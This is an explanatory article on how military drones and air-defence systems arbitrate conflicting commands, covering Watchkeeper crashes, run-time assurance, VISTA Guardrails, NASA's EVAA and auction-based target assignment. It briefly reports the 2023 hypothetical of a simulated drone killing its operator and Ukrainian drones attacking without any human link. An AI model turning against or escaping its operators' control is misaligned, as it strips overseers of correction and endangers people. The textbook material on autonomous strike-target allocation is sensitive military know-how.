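# Conflicting commands in automated military systems: how the safest option is chosen, explained and answered for

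## Why automated military systems receive conflicting commands

Military drones and air-defence systems take commands from several sources at once, including operators on the radio, onboard software, emergency rules that engineers wrote years earlier, and other machines. A command source is any person, program or pre-set rule that can direct what the system does. When two sources decide about the same action, target or moment, their decisions overlap, and sometimes the system cannot obey both. Software then chooses one command, a step called arbitration. It follows priority rules, which are written in advance and determine which command the system obeys. Designers often give the highest priority to whatever they consider safest, and people may struggle afterwards to explain why the software chose as it did.

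A landing in fog shows how a crew's commands can conflict with those of an aircraft's computer. On 2 November 2015, a British Army crew tried to land a Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about eleven metres, at Boscombe Down airfield in Wiltshire. The computer broke off the approach. The crew repeated the order to land, but the aircraft flew towards the start of its landing route, so they aborted the attempt. The computer also aborted the second approach. After discussing the problem with the civilian contractor who had authorised the flight, the crew selected "master override", a setting that cancels every automatic reason to abort. On the third approach, at a height of seven metres, the tail surfaces moved, the nose dropped to 35 degrees below the horizontal, and the aircraft hit the runway about 100 metres short of its touchdown point. Nobody was hurt. The Defence Safety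 Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes this sequence. The Register summarised the cause in its headline, *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016).

Watchkeeper crews never move the control surfaces directly; they send requests to a computer that does. Master override stopped the computer from aborting a landing automatically, but the computer still flew the aircraft. A manual abort took priority over master override, master override over the automatic aborts, and an automatic abort over an order to land. The inquiry panel listed twenty automatic causes for an abort, twelve of which the crew could also switch off individually. It noted that two of those twelve switches, for ground proximity and altitude deviation, were known to be swapped. The crew kept one of the two selected from the first approach onwards, as their reference cards advised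 for flying in cloud.

### The command sources

The operator of a Watchkeeper aircraft sits in a container on the ground and sends instructions over a data link. A ground computer checks each instruction against terrain, airspace limits and the gliding distance to an emergency landing site. The aircraft accepts only commands that pass as valid, so software can reject even a simple order from the operator.

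Higher command is the people above the operator who authorise a flight, set its limits, and can change its task, recall it or give advice. Crews of the RAF's Reaper drones routinely consult their chain of command and industry before they act on a problem, according to a later part of the inquiry by the Defence Safety Authority (2016). The inquiry's panel found that the Watchkeeper crew had not used the same opportunity to understand and control the risk.

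Mission software turns a plan into actions. On Watchkeeper it flies a route between programmed points; on some newer weapons it also searches for targets and ranks them. A safety monitor has a narrower job. It is a program that watches for one danger, such as hitting the ground, and requests a manoeuvre to avoid it. Watchkeeper's abort conditions work in roughly this way: if the aircraft strays too far sideways in the last 1,200 metres before touchdown, the computer abandons the landing and climbs away. (Some designs let simple, checked software overrule complex software near a safety limit, an arrangement called run-time assurance.)

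Pre-set emergency rules cover failures. If Watchkeeper stops receiving anything from the ground (lost link), it follows a stored procedure that takes it to an emergency recovery site unless contact returns. A safe fallback is an action like this, used when a system cannot follow or reconcile its orders.

Automated military systems also receive commands from other machines. When Watchkeeper lands, a radar beside the runway normally sends it steering data, though the radar had failed on the day of the crash. In combat, a sensor or another drone may pass on a target or claim it first. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that decisions to kill now arise from the interaction of sensors and platforms, while the law still treats each attack as the result of a single decision.

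### Five kinds of conflict

With six sorts of command source there are many possible pairings, but five kinds of conflict cover most of what matters here.

1. Monitor against monitor: over Brixton in London in January 2018, a position warning and an automatic return "home" together triggered a software error that made a small drone land in the wrong place.
2. Monitor against operator: the Watchkeeper crew ordered a landing and the aircraft's computer abandoned it.
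3. Two human controllers: a pilot tells a drone to stay over a convoy while headquarters orders it back to base.
4. Two machines claiming one target: two interceptors chase the same incoming drone and a second attacker gets through.
5. An old order against new circumstances after lost link: a drone with orders to hit a truck loses its radio connection, and an ambulance has parked beside the truck by the time it arrives.

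The Brixton case comes from the AAIB, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The convoy, the interceptors and the ambulance are invented illustrations.

Conflicts between monitor and operator have left the best public record, and it does not favour either side. In June 2018 another Watchkeeper landed too far along the runway at Aberporth in Wales. Its computer, which had failed to register the touchdown, aborted near the runway's end and climbed away to try again. The pilot cut the engine at a height of twelve metres and the aircraft glided into a tree, as Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* recounts. The official report's verdict, as quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, was that the aircraft would have completed its go-around had the crew done nothing. (The Forces News paraphrase has this backwards,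 apparently by a slip.)

Both times the human command took priority and the aircraft crashed. These crashes don't show that the computer should always take priority. An earlier Watchkeeper crashed in 2014 because its system wrongly registered a landing while the aircraft was still on final approach, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The evidence is also skewed, because investigators write long reports about overrides that end in a crash, while a crew that rightly overrules its software usually lands safely and prompts no such report.

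### Human involvement and learned software

Military writers classify systems by how much a human takes part in an engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against a target. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the usual definitions. A system with a human in the loop can select targets and apply force only after a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop acts without authorisation, but a person supervises it and can override it. A system with a human out of the loop acts without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

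The level of human control determines which human orders can still conflict with the software's own. When a human is in the loop, the system can't attack without approval, so its designers have to decide how long it waits and what it does in the meantime. When a human is on the loop, the system proceeds unless it receives an override (a human command that stops or replaces its choice), which only works if it arrives in time. When humans are out of the loop, the only human orders the system has are those given earlier. The same aircraft can also move between these levels in one flight, since a supervised drone becomes unsupervised if its radio is jammed.

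The labels can also suggest more human control than a system has. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which searches drone and camera footage for military targets, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every fifty seconds, according to The Cipher Brief. Humans still validate the targets, but the article raises the concern that tired analysts approve recommendations they cannot properly re-examine. If so, the operator is no longer an independent source of commands, even if the system's diagram still shows one. But the article also argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

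The type of software giving a command also affects how easily engineers can explain it. A hand-written rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "abort if both navigation units fail", so an engineer can read it and check whether it applied. Developers train a learned model on examples, adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit them. The model may then score one vehicle above another without containing a stated reason. Many systems will combine the two. For example, an easily read rule may permit an attack only when a learned model's confidence score, which is harder to interpret, is above a certain level.

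Most AI systems are static because they learn from fixed training data, and only continual-learning systems keep updating after deployment, Ayeza Areej explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. She adds that the recent incidents in Ukraine do not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's description of machine-learning weapons as able to adapt in real time, and therefore impossible to predict fully, seems too broad. A static model can still surprise its users when it encounters something unlike its training examples, but engineers can test the same version that is deployed.

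Hand-written rules are not always well understood either. People may be able to read each rule without understanding how all the rules behave together. After two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, Janes reported, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised both the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

### Safest for whom

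Before a rule can favour the safest option, someone must decide whose safety counts. If a strike drone loses its link beyond the front line, flying home is safest for the machine. It may not be safest for friendly forces, because an enemy who follows the drone could find its crew. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to seventy percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Coming down in an empty field may be safest for civilians. Continuing the attack is safest for the mission, in the sense that jamming cannot then defeat it.

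Watchkeeper's ranking combined two of these meanings. Its automatic aborts mostly protected the aircraft from a bad landing, but the manufacturer recommended master override when flying another circuit could put lives at greater risk, which placed people ahead of the aircraft. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* describes a test over Salisbury Plain in December 2025 that shows the same preference more clearly. A navigation fault sent an experimental drone outside its permitted area. Its flight was ended only after confirmation that it was over safe ground, so the outcome was safe even though the drone was wrecked.

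Any of the four meanings can be defensible. Problems arise when a requirement specifies only "the safest action" and a programmer has to choose a meaning, perhaps without realizing there is a choice.

### Where such systems stand in late 2026

The most famous example of a drone turning against its operator never happened. In 2023 a story spread that a simulated US Air Force drone had circumvented its training and killed the person controlling it. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reported that the Air Force said it had run no such simulation and that its spokesperson called the colonel's remarks behind the story a "hypothetical thought experiment". The story is a fair illustration of how mission software could conflict with an operator, but it isn't evidence of how any real system resolves such a conflict.

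A Ukrainian claim deserves more weight, though less than it often gets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms that New Scientist published it on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, said that two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres, then entered a "Terminator" mode in which an AI model attacked whatever it found in a set area. Nobody had a radio link to them or could watch their video. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found what Kokhanovskyy called a couple of soldiers and a truck.

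HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that no recording shows the attacks and that Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, did not oversee the test himself. People inferred the deaths from the scene. Nobody has published other proof, according to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz nevertheless treated the killings as fact in November 2026.

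If the account is accurate, the operators could not give the drones new orders, so no new order could conflict with the original one. The original order could still become outdated. The test reportedly took place during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, when friendly troops may well enter ground that was hostile at launch. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* mentions the risk of friendly fire and of attacks on civilians.

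Kokhanovskyy called it a one-off. Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the final attack, 24tv.ua reports, even for the interceptors he is now developing against Russia's Shahed attack drones. His planned battery of 64 interceptors would need humans only at that last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). However, The Cipher Brief describes another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, as designed to work without human approval for each interception. Octopus may be able to do more than the rules let its users do, but the published accounts do not make this clear.

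The Swedish demonstration of January 2026 is better documented and more modest. The drone came from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) and ran software from the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems. On a test range, it found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission and its limits and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by on a continuous connection but did not intervene, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. BAE's release does not mention the strike.

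The data link was up throughout, so this was a test with a human on the loop, although TechRadar presents it as proof that a small drone can detect, rank and attack without a link. The test showed that the software could choose a target by itself, but not how the drone would have responded to a contrary order, because the standby pilot never gave one.

Full autonomy remains rare, according to The Cipher Brief. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) nevertheless relays a New York Times report that Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy for the last stretch of an attack, for navigation through jamming or for avoiding collisions. In each of these uses, the software may have to act on an outdated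 human order or against one that has just arrived.

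## Ranking commands on a single aircraft

On a single aircraft, the simplest conflict is between a pilot or program pursuing the mission and a safety monitor. Engineers have a well-developed method for resolving it, called run-time assurance. That method does not settle the conflict when one monitor commands a climb and another commands a descent. Designers then need another rule for choosing between the monitors, and their choice of rule can determine what the drone hits.

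### Monitor, switch and backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of run-time assurance, which has four parts. The primary controller flies the mission. It can be a human pilot, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network, and engineers don't have to prove that all its commands are safe. The monitor checks the aircraft's state against a safety limit. The backup controller has a simple escape manoeuvre ready, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. The switch determines which controller's command reaches the aircraft.

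In one common version, the software repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the primary controller's latest command and predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later.
2. From that predicted position, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
3. If the simulated manoeuvre ends somewhere safe and breaks no limit on the way, the switch passes the primary controller's command.
4. If not, the switch passes the backup controller's command, while the backup can still work.

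Designers must also choose when the primary controller gets the aircraft back. An "unlatched" switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, which can make the aircraft flick between controllers. A "latched" switch waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a human's approval. (Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s out of dives, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear.)

With this design, engineers focus their proof on the monitor, the switch and the backup. They can update the primary controller without repeating that proof, which makes the design attractive for learned software that nobody can fully check. Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

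According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, researchers proposed this switch-based design, the Simplex architecture, in 1998, and one of them later described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM International published a civil standard for run-time assurance in 2017. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), calls the primary controller a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function". It allows a human to fill either role, so the software may overrule a pilot or a pilot may take over from the software.

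The standard covers conflicts between monitors only briefly. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explained before its release that the safety monitor must send the switch one unambiguous choice and that designers must supply clear priority logic. Under the standard, designers decide what that logic contains. Nagarajan and colleagues also called for more detailed research on arbitration between several monitors.

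### The safe set

A monitor needs an exact definition of "safe", so Hobbs and colleagues separate the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the limits indefinitely. For example, if the limit is that a car must not hit a wall, a car driving straight at the wall from 50 metres away is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set if it is going too fast to stop in time.

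The edge of the safe set follows from the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). To stop within a distance d, it needs v² ≤ 2ad. With 50 metres to the wall and braking of 1 m/s², the highest safe speed is √(2 × 1 × 50), or 10 m/s. At 12 m/s the car needs 72 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable even though the car is still in the constraint set.

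Better brakes would enlarge the safe set. If the car could brake twice as hard, its highest safe speed at 50 metres would rise to about 14 m/s. So a monitor can't classify a state as safe without assuming that the switch will select a particular backup manoeuvre.

Two monitors can make that assumption about different manoeuvres. If a lorry is close behind the car, for example, the monitor for the wall relies on hard braking, while the monitor for the lorry relies on keeping the speed up. Each may correctly place the car inside its own safe set, even though no single command will satisfy both. Proving that each monitor is sound therefore doesn't prove that the two are sound together.

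Engineers can rarely write the safe set of a real aircraft as a simple formula, so many monitors simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight. The simulation works well in changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

The simplest method is to rank command sources in a fixed order, as Watchkeeper did with aborts, master override and landing orders. Engineers can read such a list and test every pair in it. But the order stays the same whatever the stakes. If a designer ranks the operator above the traffic monitor, the operator's commands take priority whether the risk is a slight loss of separation or a near-certain collision.

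The highest-consequence-first rule ranks commands by comparing harms instead of using a list of sources. Each monitor estimates how bad the result would be if the aircraft ignored its request, and the monitor that estimates the worst result gets control. This lets the monitor in control change with the circumstances, but designers have to put very different harms on one scale.

Nested layers of control rank commands by the layer they come from. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with four layers: mission planning assigns tasks, flight management sets waypoints, guidance steers towards them, and the innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable. Each layer has its own monitor and backup. A command from the top passes through every check below it, so the layer nearest the control surfaces takes priority. This works well when commands from different layers conflict, for example when a planned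 route needs a turn that would stall the aircraft. It does not resolve conflicts between two monitors in the same layer, and monitors for terrain and traffic will often share a layer.

An optimiser picks the safe command closest to the one it received, so the pilot or mission software loses as little control as possible. It usually does this with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The software limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h shrinks. Within that limit, it picks the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the desired command.

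In the car example, with maximum braking of 1 m/s², h = 2d − v². If h may fall each second by no more than its current value, the highest acceleration the software allows is h/(2v) − 1. Suppose the driver demands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 50 metres from the wall. At 8 m/s, the software allows all of it. At 9 m/s, it allows only 0.06 m/s², little more than coasting. At 9.5 m/s, it brakes at about half strength, and at 10 m/s it brakes fully. A simple switch would leave the driver in control until close to 10 m/s and then brake fully.

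An optimiser can also handle several limits at once, and it will find a command that satisfies them all if one exists. If none exists, the calculation has no solution, so designers must specify in advance which limits the optimiser may breach. They often do this by attaching a penalty to each breach. These penalties effectively rank the limits, although the ranking is harder to spot than in a list.

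### The VISTA F-16 flights

The X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test experimental flight software, has provided some of the best evidence for gradual correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot on board deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, while software called Guardrails modified the pilot's commands.

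Guardrails builds on control barrier functions but has no optimiser, because the calculations that an optimiser needs scale poorly to an aircraft model. It blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the software intervenes. The weight is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot flies freely, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

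The main backup was a level 180-degree turn. Turning round kept the jet inside a geofence (a virtual boundary in the air), and staying level kept it between a minimum and maximum altitude. The software limited g-force by capping the command. When several limits applied, it used the smallest margin as the overall margin. The designers never had to rank the limits, because one manoeuvre could satisfy them all.

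In the height test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and later to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within these limits and the pilot always kept partial control, but it bobbed up and down near them as the weight shifted between pilot and backup. In the geofence test, the pilot ordered aggressive rolls towards the boundary for about 25 seconds. Guardrails held λ close to 1, and the aircraft kept flying parallel to the fence.

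A harder test combined all the limits. The pilot approached the geofence while descending, turned away, and then banked hard back towards it with the nose down. As the aircraft reached the floor, the pilot pulled up sharply. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped the command at 4 g, and kept the jet out of the forbidden airspace.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than the model assumed. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so engineers need an extra margin for the real jet. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails had no limit covering this, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

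These are the developers' own results, and Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that is commercialising such software. Still, a pilot trying to break the limits on a full-size jet is a far more demanding test than a simulation. The flights provide little evidence about monitors that need opposite manoeuvres, because the backup turn suited every limit in the tests. Blending could be dangerous in such a conflict, because averaging a sharp left turn and a sharp right turn around an obstacle gives a course straight into it.

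### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) handles conflicts between monitors. It is a research system, not a weapon. NASA built it with the Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US civil aviation. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, it is intended mainly for unpiloted aircraft.

In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, argued that a single program monitoring every hazard would be as difficult to certify as the AI it was supposed to supervise. EVAA therefore has a small, separate monitor for each hazard, much as a pilot checks the ground and then the surrounding traffic. Engineers can test each monitor separately, but they then need a way to choose between monitors whose commands conflict.

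EVAA makes the choice as follows:

1. Each monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross its safety boundary.
2. A monitor that predicts a violation requests a manoeuvre. Using a shared set of "rules of behavior", it also calculates the consequence if it does not get control.
3. The Moral Compass, a central function, compares the consequences and gives control to the monitor with the highest.
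4. Other software translates the chosen manoeuvre into commands for the autopilot.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the boundary, control can return to the mission software or pass to another monitor.

(An "Intent Manager" display keeps the operator informed.)

The rules put people before property and property before the mission, so in some circumstances EVAA may destroy the drone to avoid an aircraft with people on board. The Moral Compass picks the largest number and, despite its name, does no moral reasoning. The judgement is in the rules that produced the numbers. Skoog stressed that the architecture does not set those weights. A regulator could supply them, and they could change as a drone flew from open desert into a city's airspace.

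NASA's slides show why the weights are hard to set. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* labels a collision in the air "loss of life" and a collision with the ground "loss of property". The ground label makes sense for a drone over empty land, but a crash in a town could kill someone, so a single label for each monitor would be too crude. A diagram of the system's second phase lists risk among its map data, which could let the score depend on what is below the aircraft.

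If a broken sensor causes a monitor to warn falsely of a fatal collision, a highest-consequence rule can also give that monitor control of the aircraft over monitors with real but less serious warnings. EVAA's design includes an integrity manager that checks the health and consistency of the data, according to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. It also has a second switch for emergencies in which data integrity degrades.

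Another objection, from Hobbs and colleagues, is that EVAA responds to the most critical violation before moving to the next one, and the first manoeuvre may make the next violation unavoidable. For example, a drone might climb away from the ground and through a geofence. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both violations, such as one that evades another aircraft without flying into the ground. But Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that integration greatly increases cost and development time, and it brings back the complexity that Skoog wanted to avoid. Separate monitors seem the better choice if hazards rarely coincide, but coincidences are much more likely for a military drone flying low, near a border and among other aircraft.

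Flight tests of EVAA's first version began in May 2017, but the published results are limited. Skoog's slides show control passing between waypoint following, a geofence monitor and ground-collision avoidance near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. They present this as resolving conflicts between monitors in flight, but give no number of conflicts or failure rate. The tests therefore support the claim that the hand-over can work on a real aircraft, but they don't show how often it does.

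NASA planned to fly the next version on the HQ-90, a vertical-takeoff drone, but later reported that the pandemic had prevented the team from completing the flight tests. In simulators, the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones. Its forced-landing system matched or outperformed human pilots flying by line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. These results are encouraging for the individual functions, but they don't measure whether the Moral Compass picked the right monitor when several competed for control.

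Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reports that NASA has delivered EVAA software to other agencies for possible military and civil use. Ranking people first, then property, then the mission could suit an unarmed military drone with little change. But an armed drone's mission may be to harm people, so for the ranking to work, its designers would have to specify whose lives belong in the top category.

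### Rules without a full ranking

Designers do not always agree on how to rank two options. For example, it is not obvious whether a drone should cross a foreign border without permission or crash on its own side. A fixed list or a single scale forces designers to rank these options, whereas a rulebook can leave them unranked.

Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for self-driving cars in 2019. Each rule scores how badly a possible path would violate it, with zero meaning no violation. Some rules rank above others, some rank equally, and some pairs have no ranking. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If avoiding pedestrians ranks above staying in the lane, a path that swerves to avoid a pedestrian beats one that stays in the lane and hits them, however far the car has to swerve.

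Rulebooks compare the outcomes of whole paths, while EVAA compares monitors to decide which one should control the aircraft. A rulebook can therefore rank first a manoeuvre that no single monitor commanded. However, the software has to generate many paths and predict their outcomes, and errors in those predictions can lead it to choose a worse path.

Leaving some rules unranked can be useful. For example, a manufacturer might fix "people before property" and let the air force add its own ranking for borders and equipment. But the aircraft can fly only one path. If the rules allow several paths and nobody has written a tie-break, the choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as which path the program examined first, which then acts as a hidden priority rule.

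### One conflict under several rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A drone is flying close to a border, above rising ground and near a crewed aircraft, and its command sources send it four incompatible commands. The times below apply if the drone stays on its present path.

| Command source | Command | Time to violation | Result of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
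| Border monitor | Turn left | 2 seconds | Drone crosses the border |
| Terrain monitor | Climb | 4 seconds | Drone lost |
| Traffic monitor | Descend | 6 seconds | Drone hits the crewed aircraft |
| Operator | Hold course | None | Order disobeyed |

Under a soonest-first rule, the drone turns left. If the turn clears the border quickly, the drone then follows the terrain monitor's command and climbs. This could take it towards the crewed aircraft, since the traffic monitor's command was to descend. Dealing with the most urgent problem first may therefore make a collision, the worst outcome, more likely.

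A highest-consequence rule makes the drone descend. The drone hits the ground, and the people in the other aircraft are safe. Ranking people first, then property, then mission should produce this result if there is no better manoeuvre.

Under an operator-first rule, the drone holds course, crosses the border after two seconds and hits the ground after four. On these figures, it crashes before reaching the crewed aircraft, so the result for people is the same as under the highest-consequence rule. The descent under that rule was therefore not needed to prevent a collision.

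The descent is still easier to defend because the predictions may be wrong, for example if the terrain data contains errors. If the drone unexpectedly clears the high ground, holding course leaves it two seconds from the crewed aircraft, while descending moves it away. A good rule would therefore account for each outcome's likelihood as well as its severity and timing. In its published comparison of its 2017 and 2021 texts, ASTM similarly advises designers who rank several recovery actions to weigh the aircraft's state, the relative outcomes and the recovery times.

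None of the three rules checks whether one manoeuvre could satisfy all three monitors. Perhaps a steep left turn would avoid the border, the high ground and the crewed aircraft. An optimiser given all three limits and enough warning could find that turn, which would break only the operator's order to hold course. Nested layers wouldn't help much, because the three monitors are probably in the same layer.

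Suppose instead that the drone can avoid the crewed aircraft only by crossing the border or flying into the ground. Rules that put people first but don't rank the border against the drone would allow either. Someone would have to set that ranking before the flight, because two seconds is too short for the operator to consider a diplomatic incident.

EVAA might not follow this example's simple highest-consequence rule exactly. The diagram of its second phase includes a manoeuvre-selection step and the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence". This suggests that monitors could also rule out dangerous manoeuvres requested by other monitors, though the diagram doesn't show how. If so, the terrain monitor could rule out the descent, and the software might find a turn that avoids both collisions.

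### Mission and flight software from different suppliers

On the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, priority rules also have to work between systems made by different companies. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, and the Air Force chose RTX's Collins Aerospace to provide the mission software. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, for which the Air Force chose Shield AI's software.

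Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and carries out the manoeuvres that the mission software requests. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-controlled interfaces meant to let the Air Force change the mission software without rebuilding the rest of the aircraft. This resembles the nested design, with different suppliers responsible for different layers.

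The flight software is closer to the control surfaces, so it presumably makes the final decision on whether a turn is within the aircraft's limits. Public descriptions of the programme don't give the full priority rules. They leave unclear which supplier's software contains the monitors for terrain, traffic and airspace, and which monitor takes priority if they conflict. They also don't show what information the mission software receives when the flight software refuses or changes a command. If it receives none, it may keep planning as though the aircraft had made the turn.

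On VISTA, the pilot's stick inputs went to Guardrails, which calculated a permitted g-force and roll rate. Lockheed Martin's software, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, converted the g-force into a pitch-rate command. Lower layers then worked out how to move the control surfaces. Guardrails could change the pilot's request but never moved the surfaces directly. The pilot could disengage Guardrails and did so at the end of one test.

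A collaborative combat aircraft has no pilot on board to do this. A human override has to arrive by radio, and the onboard software must then determine whether it ranks above the mission software, the flight software or both. Engineers can't fully settle that ranking by testing each supplier's software separately. Nagarajan and colleagues note that engineers may apply run-time assurance to individual functions and also to the larger function they form together. When one company supplies a jet's mission software and another supplies its flight software, someone needs the authority to set the priority rules for the whole aircraft and the access to test them.

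## Dividing decisions among several drones or air-defence systems

On a single aircraft, every command passes through one switch before it reaches the controls, but a group of drones or missile batteries often has no common switch. Each machine chooses from its own information, so two of them may attack the same target, or neither may attack it. Engineers try to prevent both errors by dividing up the targets beforehand, a step called target assignment.

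### Central assignment and auctions

In central assignment, one computer divides the targets among the drones. Each drone reports its position, fuel and weapons. The computer scores every pairing of drone and target, then picks the combination with the highest total. If each drone takes one target, a standard procedure called the Hungarian method finds the best combination without checking them all. Because only this computer assigns targets, the drones have no overlapping decisions to reconcile. But *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) points out that this design concentrates communication, computation and authority in one place. A drone that cannot reach the computer gets no new assignment.

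In an auction, the drones do the scoring. Each drone calculates a target's value to it, given its own position and fuel, and sends that number as a bid. The highest bidder gets the target. A simple auction still needs an auctioneer to collect the bids, so it keeps part of the weakness of central assignment.

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm has four steps:

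1. **Bid.** Each drone builds an ordered list of targets, called a bundle. It keeps adding the target that raises the value of its list the most, as long as its bid beats the highest bid it knows of for that target.
2. **Share.** Each drone sends its neighbours its record of the highest bid for every target, the name of the bidder and the age of the information.
3. **Drop.** A drone that learns of a higher bid for one of its targets removes that target and every target it added afterwards. It had scored the later targets on the assumption that it would also visit the earlier one, so those scores are out of date.
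4. **Repeat.** The drones bid again, and continue until their records stop changing.

Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the scoring, this process ends with no target assigned twice. The drones only have to agree on the bids and on which target each bid is for, so they don't need identical information about the battlefield. If two drones disagree by 200 metres about where a truck is, their bids may be poor, but one bid will still be higher.

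The algorithm also guarantees at least half of the best possible total value if gains diminish, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable because the team has taken on another one, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025). Photographing a bridge meets this condition because a second photograph adds less than the first. The condition fails when the tasks are jamming a radar and striking the launcher it protects, because the strike is worth more once a drone has the jamming task. According to the paper, many realistic problems break the condition, which removes the guarantee and can stop the drones from reaching agreement.

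Designers can partly fix this. Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on other tasks in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*. A drone can bid pessimistically, only after another drone has taken the partner task, or optimistically, on the assumption that another drone will take it. Both strategies require designers to know the dependencies in advance, but some appear only during a mission.

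### Two drones and two targets

Suppose two drones can each attack one target, and their software scores the targets as follows.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 7 |
| Drone B | 8 | 3 |

In the first round, both drones bid on target 1, A with 9 and B with 8. They share their bids, and B withdraws because A's bid is higher. In the second round, B bids 3 on target 2. A is already committed to target 1, so B wins target 2 and the process ends with a total of 9 + 3 = 12.

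The best assignment sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, for a total of 7 + 8 = 15. Taking the highest bid first doesn't find this assignment, because A's bid of 9 for target 1 doesn't reflect how much worse B would do at target 2. Sending A to target 1 instead gains two points, but moving B to target 2 loses five.

The result is still 80 percent of the best total, well above the guaranteed half. The guarantee holds here because each winning bid can block at most two pairings from the best assignment, one that uses the same drone and one that uses the same target. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or the algorithm would have picked it first. A's bid of 9 blocked pairings worth 7 and 8, a total of 15, which is within the limit of twice the bid, or 18. The auction's total can come close to half of the best. If A scored the targets at 10 and 9.9, and B scored them at 9.9 and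 0, the auction would reach 10 out of a possible 19.8.

Better bids can recover some of this loss. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a method in which robots bid on clusters of neighbouring targets, so that each bid reflects a sensible route rather than a single stop. In the developers' tests, teams achieved roughly 90 percent or more of the best result and agreed on an allocation within 14 rounds.

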